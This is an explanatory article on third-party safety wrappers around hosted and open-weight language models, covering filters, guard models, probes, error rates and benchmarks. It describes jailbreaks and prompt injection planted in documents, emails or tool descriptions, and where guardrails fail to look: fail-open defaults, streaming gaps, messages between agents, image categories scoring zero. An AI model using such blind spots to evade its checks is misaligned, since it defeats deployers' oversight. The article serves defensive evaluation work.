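# Third-party safety wrappers around other companies' AI models

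## What is a third-party safety wrapper?

A third-party safety wrapper is software that one company places around another company's language model. It checks the text going into the model, the text coming out, or the actions the model tries to take, and can alter or block any of them. The wrapper does not change the model itself. Suppliers usually sell such software as "guardrails" or "content filters".

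A pharmacy chain might have a chatbot on its website that answers questions about refills, opening hours and side effects. Instead of training its own language model, the chain pays a company such as Google for access to one over the internet, and it buys a filter from a second firm. When a customer types a question, the pharmacy's server first sends it to the filter, which returns a score. If the score is low enough, the server sends the question to the model, then runs the answer through the filter too. The customer sees only the end result. This two-supplier arrangement is invented, but pharmacy companies do build on rented models. CVS Health, for example, is building a consumer platform with Google's Gemini tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CVS unveils Health 100, its new Google-powered consumer engagement platform*.

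In this example, Google is the model builder, its model is the underlying model, and the pharmacy is the deployer because it offers the whole system to the public. Google and the pharmacy have quite different powers.

| Party | What it receives | What it can change | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model builder | Question, answer and the model's internal states | The model and the builder's own filters | A model version, or the pharmacy's access |
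| Wrapper supplier | The text the pharmacy sends for checking; nothing if the filter runs on the pharmacy's own servers | The filter's rules or its trained classifier | The filter, if the supplier hosts it |
| Deployer | Question, answer and the filter's scores | Its instructions to the model, the filter's settings, the choice of both suppliers | The wrapper, and some of the builder's filters |

The builder can cut off a customer's access or retire a model. Ansari (2026) compared four providers in *Beyond Training* and found that Anthropic's usage policy allows it to slow, suspend or end a customer's access, and that OpenAI, Google and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, all have procedures for retiring models with notice.

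*How we use Lakera Guard to secure our LLMs* (McMillin, Wood and colleagues, 2024) describes a third-party wrapper in use at the file-storage company Dropbox. Dropbox ruled out sending prompts to a third party for checking, so the supplier, Lakera, delivers its filter as a package that Dropbox runs on its own machines. The filter returns confidence scores for jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and for prompt injection (text containing instructions that manipulate a model). Each Dropbox service handles the scores in its own way. The prompt then goes to a rented model such as GPT-4 or to LLaMA 3, which Dropbox hosts itself, and the reply goes through a moderation check. Dropbox also writes that it has invested in Lakera's success, which is a reason to treat its praise for the product with some caution.

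### The wrapper and the builder's own protections

The pharmacy's chatbot has some protections from Google that the pharmacy didn't buy. Google trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and that tendency is stored in the model's parameters, which the pharmacy can't access. Google also runs filters on its own servers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) makes the same distinction for OpenAI's products. The company trains its models to respond safely, then adds separate layers that examine inputs and outputs.

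How much of this a deployer can turn off varies. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons are always active, while customers set the level for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. A deployer with its own moderation can ask Google for the ratings without the blocking. Google's *Safety settings* states that the adjustable filters are off by default because Google considers the model safe enough without them. When a cloud company hosts another company's model, the host may set the rules. According to Microsoft's *Content filters*, every customer of its Azure OpenAI service can adjust the filters but needs approval to turn them partly or fully off.

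Whether a filter counts as "third-party" therefore depends on whose model it is used with. An OpenAI filter is a third-party wrapper around Gemini but not around an OpenAI model. AWS sells its filter for models on its own cloud and, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* advertises, for models from OpenAI and Google that run elsewhere. This is possible because customers can submit any text to the filter without calling a model, as AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) explains.

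In *SoK*, a survey of defences against jailbreaks, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) state formally that an attack succeeds only if the wrapper allows the exchange and the model still produces harmful text. The value of a wrapper therefore depends on how often it fails on the same messages as the model.

In an example from McMillin and colleagues, a filter blocks 90% of malicious prompts and the model already stops 85%, which they count as a net improvement of only 5%. That is the lowest possible gain, because it assumes the filter catches everything the model would have refused anyway. If the filter caught all of the 15% that the model lets through, the gain would be 15 percentage points, and if the two failed independently, it would be 13.5 (90% of 15). Only a test of the filter and model together can show the actual gain, and the result applies to that particular pair.

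### Closed and open-weight models

A closed model stays on servers controlled by its builder or a licensed cloud company, and customers reach it through an API, a programming interface over the internet. The builder can change the model at any time. A change made without a new version name or prior notice is called a silent update. Builders often let customers request a fixed, dated version, which engineers call version pinning, but a pinned version is available only until the builder retires it.

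A wrapper around a closed model works on text alone. Ansari found no provider that gives customers the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Even the model's written reasoning is only partly available. Anthropic can return it in full, OpenAI returns summaries, and Google's API returns a cryptographic signature in its place. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) calls external filters the best option with this kind of access, but objects that by the time a filter checks the response, the attack has already worked on the model. That objection is too strong for a chatbot, because a filter can still hold back the reply before anyone reads it. However, the filter does have less information than the model's builder.

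With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The pharmacy could pick a version, keep it for years, and know that no one will replace it overnight. It could also attach an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states instead of its text. (If it rents the open-weight model from a hosting company, it gives up some of this control again.)

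Downloading an open-weight model does not include the builder's filters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which covers a family of open-weight models, warns that some companies will need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's hosted products, and that after release OpenAI can neither add protections nor revoke access. A company that deploys an open-weight model therefore has more need of a wrapper than one that uses a hosted model. But the wrapper protects only that company's service. Anyone else who downloads the same model can run it without the wrapper, or fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) until it stops refusing.

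### Why add an outside layer

Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enmo Safety*, a study from Intel, that most teams that deploy a language model cannot retrain it. If these teams want safety measures beyond the builder's, they have to add them from outside the model.

Organisations often want rules specific to their own use. A pharmacy might forbid its chatbot to suggest doses for small children, a rule that would be unsuitable in a tool for hospital doctors. Drawing on experience at IBM, Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) argue in *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* that model builders train to general principles that are often vague and outside their customers' control, while each organisation has its own rules. Their example is how an assistant should talk about competitors, for which they found hardly any ready-made training data. AWS gives the example of a bank whose assistant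 should avoid investment advice. The bank describes the topic in a sentence or two, and the filter blocks questions and answers that involve it.

Large companies also use many models at once and do not want to rewrite their rules for each one. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal sends its language-model traffic through a single gateway. The gateway handles more than 100 models and roughly 200 billion tokens (word fragments) a day. Some of the models are closed, such as Gemini and Claude, and others are open-weight models that PayPal runs in its own private network. For uses that require it, a shared layer finds personal and payment data in a prompt and blocks, removes or disguises the data before the prompt goes to an outside provider. PayPal built its own gateway after trying an off-the-shelf one, partly because the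 off-the-shelf one could not handle live voice traffic or enforce spending limits.

A single policy can still affect models differently. Khan and colleagues put the same wrapper around six models. It significantly lowered the share of unsafe responses on two of them, from 12.9% to 7.1% and from 10.2% to 3.6%, but made no significant difference on the other four. The wrapper both filters and adds safety instructions to the prompt, so its effect depends partly on how each model responds to those instructions. A pure filter would probably vary less, though its results also depend on what the model writes.

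A third-party filter is also separate from the model, so a training change that weakens the model's refusals does not touch the filter's own code. This fits well with the strategy described in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in which developers layer safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage. The update reports that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But a separate supplier does not guarantee a good check. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026), a post from Mozilla.ai, says that guardrails receive far less scrutiny than the models they govern. In its team's work on advice for refugees, text-only guardrails often approved answers they could not verify, and gave different scores under identical policies in English and Farsi. The pharmacy's filter would likewise have trouble catching a polite,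 on-topic answer that gives the wrong dose.

### How to measure a wrapper's errors

Many wrappers return a score for each message and flag or block any message whose score reaches a threshold the deployer sets. Suppose the pharmacy tests its filter on 100 harmless and 100 harmful messages, and the filter can give only four different scores.

| Score | Harmless messages | Harmful messages | False-positive rate with the threshold here | Detection rate with the threshold here |
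|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 50 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 30 | 5% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 20% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 80 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags. The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful messages that it flags. With the threshold at 0.7, the filter flags every message that scores 0.7 or 0.9, which are 5 of the 100 harmless messages and 80 of the 100 harmful ones. These two rates, 5% and 80%, are the filter's operating point. Lowering the threshold makes the filter flag more harmful messages, but it also annoys more customers by flagging more harmless ones.

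AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the filter's performance independently of any threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. The messages in the table form 10,000 such pairs. The harmful message scores higher in 9,000 of them and ties in 795, so the AUROC is (9,000 + 397.5) / 10,000, or about 0.94. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect filter would give 1.

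A filter can have a good AUROC and still have a bad operating point. Suppose the messages are the model's replies, and the builder releases a version with a different writing style that lowers every score by 0.2. The messages still rank in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.94. But if the pharmacy leaves its threshold at 0.7, the filter now catches 50 of the harmful messages instead of 80.

The table's even split between harmful and harmless messages also makes the filter look better than it would in most real traffic, where harmful messages are rare. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that catches 80% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will flag 80 harmful messages and 4,995 harmless ones out of every 100,000.

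Studies of attacks often report other figures, and Wang and colleagues distinguish two that are easily confused. The pass-guardrail rate is the share of attacks that the wrapper fails to flag, or 100% minus the detection rate on those attacks. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce a harmful answer from the wrapper and model together. A low attack success rate may be due more to the model's refusals than to the wrapper.

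### From comment moderation to guard models

The technique is older than the chatbots. In 2017 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released Perspective API, which scored readers' comments for toxicity so that publishers could decide which to hold back. OpenAI's Moderation API followed in 2022, and in 2023 Meta published Llama Guard, an early guard model, which is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) classes both as "wrapper-level filters" and notes that they sort text into fixed categories of harm and miss what the categories and the labelled examples leave out.

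Open-source toolkits appeared at about the same time. *AgentTrust* (2026) lists NeMo Guardrails, Rebuff and Vigil. NeMo Guardrails, from 2023, lets deployers write their own rules for a conversation and apply them to any model. Rebuff and Vigil are simpler scanners that compare incoming text with known attacks. By October 2025 OpenAI had released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard model that reads the deployer's written policy each time it checks a message, so deployers can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI conceded that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

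## How does a wrapper check a request?

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's chatbot how much ibuprofen to give a three-year-old. The chatbot can search medicine leaflets and call a tool (a function in other software) that looks up the customer's past orders. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five places where a deployer can add checks with NeMo Guardrails, the company's open-source toolkit: the customer's message, the retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, the tool calls and the reply. Checks on the message and the reply are the most common.

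### From question to reply

The pharmacy's server can run the input check before it calls the model or at the same time. OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes both options for its Guardrails library, which also works with other companies' models. The library masks personal data before the model call, because the model should never receive the original text, and checks for jailbreaks while the model runs.

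Running a check alongside the model avoids most of the delay the check would add, but it can also let the model act before the check finishes. OpenAI's Agents SDK is a separate toolkit for building agents, systems in which a model calls tools over several steps. Its input checks run in parallel with the model by default, and OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have run tools by the time a check blocks the request. This is a bigger problem if the tool places an order than if it looks one up. A deployer can make the SDK wait for the check, but this slows the reply.

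The leaflet search brings in text that the customer did not write. An attacker who can edit a stored document can hide instructions to the model in it (indirect prompt injection), and a check on the customer's message will not find them. NeMo's retrieval checks can filter out such passages before they reach the model. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes another option, a separate endpoint that deployers can use to check retrieved text or tool data without asking the model for a reply.

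The model then receives the question, the leaflet and the pharmacy's instructions, and begins to write. If it needs the customer's past orders, it writes a tool call, made up of the tool's name and arguments such as a customer number. Other software carries out the call, so a wrapper in that software can check the arguments before the tool runs and the result afterwards. In the Agents SDK, a tool check can allow the call, reject it with a message to the model, or stop the whole run. Deployers can also require a person to approve a call. According to OpenAI's guide to approvals, the SDK then pauses the run before the tool is used, and the deployer can store the run until a reviewer decides.

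The output check reads the reply. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made with NVIDIA, points out that an innocent request can produce a harmful answer, so the output check would be needed even if the input check were perfect. For instance, the ibuprofen question is harmless, but a wrong dose in the answer could hurt a child.

Finally, the wrapper or the deployer's own code allows, edits, blocks or escalates the message. Editing might mean masking a phone number, and blocking usually means sending a standard refusal instead of the reply. Escalation passes an unclear case to a person or a slower model. *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard* (2025) says that Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's guard model, has a third label for such cases, "controversial". *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a similar guard for agents, which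 chooses between executing an action, asking the user and refusing.

Many deployers escalate only when the guard model's confidence is low, so its confidence has to match its accuracy. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured the average gap between the two in *UNIGUARD*. For every public guard model they tested, the gap was above 30 percentage points on at least one kind of input that differed from the model's training data. Such a model might be 95% confident in judgments that are right only 65% of the time, and the pharmacy's staff would never review the doubtful replies.

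### Rules and small classifiers

Wang and colleagues classify wrappers in six ways. Three are especially useful here: the technique (rules, trained classifiers or language models), the amount of text examined at once (a word fragment, a message or a whole conversation), and whether the wrapper needs access to the underlying model's internals.

Pattern rules search for fixed words or text formats, such as a banned phrase or a 16-digit payment card number. They take almost no time. WhyLabs' *Benchmarks*, an older set of vendor figures, lists 0 milliseconds for regular expressions (formulas that match text) on a modest cloud server. It is also easy to see why a rule blocked something. But rules are easy to evade. For example, a rule against the word "overdose" misses misspellings, translations and paraphrases such as "how many is too many".

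If the pharmacy changes models, a rule that checks customers' messages will work as before, but a rule that checks replies may not. Some wrappers look for keywords in the reply to decide whether a jailbreak has worked. If such a rule identifies refusals by a stock apology, and a new model version words its refusals differently, the rule will wrongly classify them as harmful answers.

Small text classifiers learn from labelled examples. *AgentTrust* mentions Meta's Prompt Guard and a prompt-injection detector from ProtectAI. Both build on DeBERTa, a family of compact language models that developers often use to label text. The version of Prompt Guard that Wang and colleagues tested has 86 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as a typical guard model. On WhyLabs' server, a toxicity classifier took 102 milliseconds on average, and a check that measures how closely a prompt resembles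 known jailbreaks took 64 milliseconds.

OpenAI explains that a traditional classifier isn't given the safety policy itself. It is trained on examples that people have labelled according to the policy, so a deployer who changes the policy must retrain the classifier. Classifiers can also be less accurate on text unlike their training examples. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compares several ways of keeping an agent to its assigned job. A fine-tuned classifier did well on the agents in its training data but worse on new ones. Comparing requests with stored examples worked poorly on unfamiliar requests, and the examples became hard to maintain. The developers chose a general-purpose language model instead.

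### Guard models

Llama Guard 3 is a guard model that checks for a fixed list of harms. Meta made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. Each call puts the user's prompt, and optionally the reply, into a template that lists 14 hazards, according to *Llama Guard* in Mozilla.ai's documentation. The guard model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the hazards it found. To get a score instead of a label, a deployer can take the probability of "unsafe" from the first token the model generates, according to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*. The deployer can then set a threshold on that score.

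The fixed list of 14 hazards fits some businesses badly. It includes specialised financial, medical or legal advice, so Llama Guard 3 might flag many correct answers from the pharmacy's chatbot. The list also has no category specifically for wrong doses. Meta cautions that judging defamation, intellectual property and election claims may require up-to-date facts.

Guard models of this kind are weaker at judging agents' actions. *AgentTrust* notes that Llama Guard classifies a command that deletes every file on a computer based on the surrounding text, not on the fact that the deletion can't be undone. Pham and colleagues found that guard models trained on prompts or replies often fail when the same harm appears in a record of an agent's steps.

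OpenAI's moderation service also has a fixed list. Its documentation names 13 categories, all to do with harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content or violence. None of them covers bad medical advice. For each category, the service returns a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1, and the deployer decides what to do with them. OpenAI advises against blocking automatically, partly because a refusal that discusses harmful content can trigger a flag.

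Mozilla.ai's open-source wrapper around OpenAI's moderation service rejects text if OpenAI flags it or if any category scores above 0.5, according to the wrapper's page, *OpenAI Moderation*. Mozilla.ai added the second condition itself, so another deployer can use the same service and block different messages. The results could also shift when OpenAI upgrades the classifier.

A guard model can run without the underlying model, but its training may make it better suited to some models' writing than others'. For example, the English training data for Llama Guard 3 includes replies by Llama 2 and Llama 3. Replies from another company's model, or from a much later Llama, could resemble that data less.

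Guard models are usually fast. In tests by Wang and colleagues on data-centre graphics processors, Llama Guard added a negligible delay to ordinary requests, and most other wrappers added no more than about half a second. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before answering, was among the slowest. A guard model added more delay when it checked replies than when it checked prompts, because it had to wait for the underlying model to finish. Some input checks shortened the average response time on attacks, because the underlying model didn't have to answer blocked requests.

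Other guard models take a written policy as input each time they run. The pharmacy's policy could be as short as "flag any reply that gives a dose for a child under six". OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about how the policy applies before it gives a conclusion. Artificial Analysis puts IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma in the same group. The policy Artificial Analysis wrote to test gpt-oss-safeguard has definitions, a list of violations, exceptions for uses such as news and fiction, and six short examples.

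According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), this model handles only text, and deployers can set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high. OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of guard model can be too slow and expensive to run on everything. For its own products, OpenAI uses small classifiers to find content about subjects such as biology or self-harm, then runs an internal reasoning model on only that content. Sometimes the user can continue while that model runs, and OpenAI intervenes later if the model finds something unsafe. In some recent launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing power.

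### Language models as judges

A deployer can also ask the underlying model to judge its own traffic instead of using a dedicated guard model. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Concepts*, the NeMo Guardrails toolkit sends the model a prompt asking whether a message or reply is acceptable, and a short program called a parser turns the answer into a yes or no. Each self-check requires an extra call to the underlying model.

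NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* describes performance as "strongly dependent" on how well the model follows the checking prompt, so any change to the model can change the check. Reasoning models can also run out of tokens before they give a visible answer, because NeMo's default limit of 1,024 tokens covers both the reasoning and the answer. NeMo treats the resulting empty answer as unsafe and blocks the message. A new model version that reasons at greater length could therefore make the pharmacy's chatbot refuse ordinary questions without any change to the wrapper.

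Self-checks can also let dangerous questions through, because a jailbreak that gets the model to answer a question may also get it to approve the question.

NeMo's other checks vary in how much they need the underlying model. According to NVIDIA's guide to running checks, the content-safety and topic checks use their own models, so they keep running when the deployer switches the underlying model. But the rules that steer a conversation use up to three calls to a language model. These calls identify what the customer wants, choose the next step and write the reply. The developer can avoid some of them by writing the steps and replies in advance.

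SmoothLLM, one of the wrappers that Wang and colleagues tested, also relies on the underlying model's behaviour. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each, and has the model answer them all. It then uses a vote over the answers to decide whether the original request was safe. The method works best on jailbreaks that need an exact string of characters, and only if the underlying model refuses once that string is broken.

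A separate general-purpose model can act as the judge instead. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a check that sends up to the last ten turns of a conversation to a model of the deployer's choice, which helps detect attacks spread over several messages. The judge returns a confidence score and a reason. OpenAI recommends starting with a threshold of 0.7 and notes that smaller models' scores are noisier. The median delay ranged from 1.5 seconds with GPT-4.1 mini to 7.4 seconds with GPT-5, and with GPT-5 one check in twenty took more than 12 seconds. If the judge is a hosted model, its builder can change or retire it, so the deployer has to track changes to two models.

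### Activation probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. A simple activation probe takes the list from one layer, *h*, and computes

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *w* is a list of learned weights, one for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. To find *w* and *b*, a developer runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model and fits the values that best separate the two groups. The probe adds very little computation because the model has to calculate *h* anyway. It can also give a score before the model has written a single word.

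Wang and colleagues describe several related methods. JBShield compares the internal states that jailbreaks and harmless prompts produce. GradSafe and Gradient Cuff use gradients, which measure how a small change in the model's parameters or input would affect its output. Calculating gradients takes extra computation, and Gradient Cuff was among the slowest wrappers in the tests.

All of these methods need access to the model's internals, so the pharmacy could use them only with an open-weight model that it runs itself. A probe also fits only the model it was trained on, because in a different model the list may have a different length, or the same position may stand for something else. A probe may still work after a smaller update to the same model, but this has to be tested.

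The table compares the seven types. The delays come from different machines and different tests, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Type | Added delay | What it receives | What it tends to miss | What it depends on in the underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | About 0 ms | Messages, replies or tool arguments | Paraphrases, misspellings, translations | Input: nothing. Output: set phrases and format |
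| Small text classifier | Roughly 60 to 100 ms on a modest server | Usually one message or reply | Text unlike its training examples | Input: nothing. Output: writing style |
| Guard model with a fixed list of harms | Usually up to 0.5 s; longer if it reasons first | A message, a reply or both | Harms not on the list; facts it doesn't know; whether an action is reversible | Input: nothing. Output: writing style, language and format |
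| Guard model that reads a written policy | Rises with reasoning effort | The policy plus a message, reply or conversation | Harms the policy leaves out; facts it doesn't know | Input: nothing. Output: writing style, language and format |
| Self-check by the underlying model | One more call to that model per check | Whatever the deployer puts in the checking prompt | Mistakes the model cannot recognise as its own | Nearly everything: judgment, obedience to the prompt, length of reasoning, form of the answer |
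| General-purpose model as judge | Median of 1.5 to 7.4 s in OpenAI's test | Several turns of conversation | Harms its prompt leaves out; facts it doesn't know | Input: nothing. Output: writing style and format. The judge is a second model that can change |
| Activation probe | Very small in principle | The model's internal states | Harms unlike its training examples; anything outside the model, such as a tool's effects | The exact parameters and the layer it reads; needs access to internals |

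"Nothing" in the last column means that the check gives a message the same score whichever model the deployer uses. A new model may still be vulnerable to different attacks, which an input check that protected the old model may not catch.

### Streaming

Most chatbots stream their replies, showing the text piece by piece as the model writes it. An output check needs enough text to judge, so the deployer must either hold text back or show it unchecked. OpenAI's moderation service returns the scores for a streamed reply only after the model has finished writing it. If the pharmacy streams without holding text back, the parent will have read the ibuprofen dose before the score arrives.

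Other products check the reply in pieces. By default, NeMo Guardrails collects 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, and checks them together with the last 50 tokens of the previous piece. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* explains that, by default, it also shows each piece to the user before checking it. If a piece fails the check, the stream stops with an error message, but the text already shown remains. A deployer can choose to have each piece checked before it is shown, but the user then has to wait for each check.

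Splitting a reply can also separate a statement from its context. Suppose the chatbot writes "for a child of three" at token 100 and gives the dose at token 260. NeMo's second check covers tokens 151 to 400, so it includes the dose but not the child's age. Unless the checking prompt also contains the customer's question, an overdose for a toddler may look like a normal adult dose.

The defaults differ between suppliers:

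- Amazon Bedrock holds back each piece until the scan is complete, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, though deployers can choose an asynchronous mode.
- LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, collects the entire reply, checks it with OpenAI's service and then releases or blocks it, as LiteLLM's *OpenAI Moderation* describes. This is safe, but the user loses the benefit of streaming.
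- OpenAI's Guardrails library waits for all checks unless the deployer turns streaming on. With streaming on, OpenAI warns that harmful content "may briefly appear".
- Portkey, a commercial gateway, calls its output checks on streamed text "informational only". It reports the result, and the deployer's own software has to act on it.

One version of Qwen3Guard checks each token as the model writes it. It doesn't have to wait for a whole piece of text, but it has to classify unfinished sentences.

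### When the check itself breaks

A wrapper can crash, time out or lose its connection. If it fails open, traffic passes unchecked until someone repairs it, while a wrapper that fails closed stops the chatbot from answering even harmless questions, such as what the opening hours are.

OpenAI's Guardrails library fails open by default. When a check cannot run, the library reports that the check was not triggered, and the conversation continues. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe", which could easily mislead a deployer. A strict setting raises an error instead. The *Quickstart* gives an invalid model name as an example of such a failure. If a builder retired a model that the pharmacy used as a judge, the model's name would presumably become invalid. Under the default setting, the check would then stop working without customers or staff noticing any interruption.

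Mend, a commercial supplier, also lets the request continue by default if its check cannot run, but it marks the result so that the deployer's code can tell this apart from a check that found no problem. Arcjet, a security company whose product plugs into the Agents SDK, instead denies the tool call by default. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* explains that the agent then receives a message about the denial.

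With a hosted moderation service, a few lines of the deployer's code may determine whether a reply is blocked when moderation fails. If OpenAI's moderation step cannot finish, the response can contain an error instead of scores. OpenAI's sample code checks for this error and stops if it finds one. Code that only checks for a flag might let the reply through, because an error contains no flag.

### What an outside wrapper misses

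*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) emphasises that a control can check only the actions that pass through the point where the deployer has put it. When a model searches the web or runs code on its builder's servers, the whole tool call may take place there, where the deployer's wrapper cannot stop it.

Tool checks in the Agents SDK apply to functions the deployer defines, but not to tools OpenAI hosts or to the built-in tools for operating a computer, running commands and editing files. Arcjet says its own product for the SDK has similar gaps and also doesn't cover tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. The pharmacy could still check the chatbot's final reply, but by then a web search might have sent a customer's medical details to another company.

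When a system has several agents, messages between them can go unchecked. In the Agents SDK, input checks run only on the first agent and output checks only on the one that writes the final answer. If the first agent passes a customer's question to a second, and the second consults a third, the messages between them are checked only if the deployer adds checks to the tools used along the way.

Hidden reasoning, which OpenAI and Google do not return in full, is harder to work around. Suppose the pharmacy's model cannot find a child's dose in the leaflet and guesses one from the adult dose. The reasoning might show that the model guessed, while the reply just states a dose confidently. A wrapper that receives only the reply cannot detect the guess. Full access would not solve the problem completely, since a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer.

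A wrapper may check only part of the text it receives. OpenAI's moderation service checks tool-call arguments and tool results when these appear in the conversation. It does not check the tools' names, descriptions or schemas (the definitions of what arguments each tool accepts). The model reads this text too, and a tool from a careless or malicious supplier could have instructions hidden in its description.

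The service also does not classify audio, and only 6 of its 13 categories work on images. If a deployer submits an image without text, the other seven categories, which include hate and harassment, score 0. A racist poster would therefore score 0 for hate, and a deployer who did not know about this rule could think the image had passed the check.

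## How often do wrappers get it wrong?

A wrapper can miss harmful messages and flag harmless ones even when the underlying model hasn't changed, and a new model version can cause additional errors. In recent tests, the better wrappers caught roughly 80% to 90% of familiar kinds of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged about 2% to 10% of harmless ones. They did much worse on newly written prompts, prompts in some other languages, and the actions of agents.

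Many studies report a score called F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

In the pharmacy's test with the threshold at 0.7, the filter flagged 80 of the 100 harmful messages and 5 harmless ones. Its precision is 80/85, or 94%, its detection rate is 80%, and its F1 is 0.86. A perfect filter would score 1. A deployer can't tell from F1 alone whether a filter misses too much or flags too much.

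### Results on public test sets

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them harmful. The best F1 on prompts was 0.91. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.87, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 0.73, and the first Llama Guard scored 0.40. Three large language models voted on the correct label for each text, and people intervened only when no model in the majority could quote a passage to support its vote. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be disagreements about borderline texts.

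*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* reports worse results from tests of 14 guard models on 79,331 samples. The best detection rate was 84%, and some larger models, including gpt-oss-safeguard and a 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard, missed up to 75% of unsafe content. The choice of texts probably explains part of the difference. One of the four sources was RealToxicityPrompts. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) excluded that set from its collection of 40 because it contains unfinished sentences for a model to complete and because an automated tool assigned its labels.

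The written policy also affects the score. Bassani and Sanchez asked Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model, to moderate Toxic Chat, a set of prompts from real users of a public chatbot. Its F1 was 0.42 with the moderation prompt from Mistral's developers and 0.67 with the policy of MD-Judge, a guard model. The two policies covered much the same harms but differed in wording and structure.

Three other tests include enough detail to calculate both kinds of error. Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) compares pattern rules with a small DeBERTa classifier on a roughly even mix of attacks and harmless prompts. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tests Llama Guard 3 on a curated set of violations and on AgentDojo, in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads during office, travel or banking tasks. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really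 Protect AI Agents?* runs small prompt-injection detectors on 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables with planted instructions, plus 11,248 harmless prompts. The false-positive rates for Mozilla.ai's test are calculated from its precision figures and sample sizes.

| Wrapper | Test | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Red Hat, attacks and harmless prompts | 17% | 3% |
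| Small DeBERTa classifier | Red Hat, same prompts | 82% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | *What Can Be Enforced?*, curated violations | 85% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | *What Can Be Enforced?*, AgentDojo | 54% | 10% |
| Deepset detector | *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, emails | 100% | About 56% |
| PIGuard detector | Same emails | 96% | About 26% |
| Sentinel detector | Same emails | 82% | About 6% |
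| Sentinel detector | Tables from the same test | 2% | About 7% |

Sentinel caught most of the attacks in emails but almost none in tables. Llama Guard 3's detection rate fell by 31 percentage points between its two tests, which *What Can Be Enforced?* attributes to a mismatch between the harms Llama Guard screens for and the rules an agent can break. Mozilla.ai's test of injection detectors used ordinary prompts as its harmless examples, so it doesn't show how often a detector would flag a harmless email.

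The Deepset detector caught every attack in the emails but flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. Red Hat points out that a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful prompts. Nineteen of the 40 test sets in GuardBench contain nothing harmless. Bassani and Sanchez advise using such sets to find a model's weaknesses rather than to prove its strengths.

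The choice of threshold also affects how often a wrapper gets it wrong. OpenAI, Cloudflare and others now offer fast, cheap classifiers called "decision models". In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) say they have noticed people using the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task.

Most of these tests leave out the hosted filters that many companies buy, but *Poly-Guard* (2025) covers 19 systems, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, Amazon's Bedrock filter and OpenAI's moderation service. Its test set spans eight fields, including finance and law. According to *PolyGuard*, the conference version of the same study, many systems' scores varied widely across risk categories. The pharmacy would therefore learn little from an average score about how well a filter handles medicines.

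Some public tests may also be too easy to separate good guard models from mediocre ones. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a small classifier (395 million parameters) and a reasoning guard model on the same data, then removed only the reasoning. The reasoning did not improve accuracy. The classifier averaged an F1 of 0.83. Na suggests that reasoning might still help on tests harder than those now available.

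### Newly written prompts

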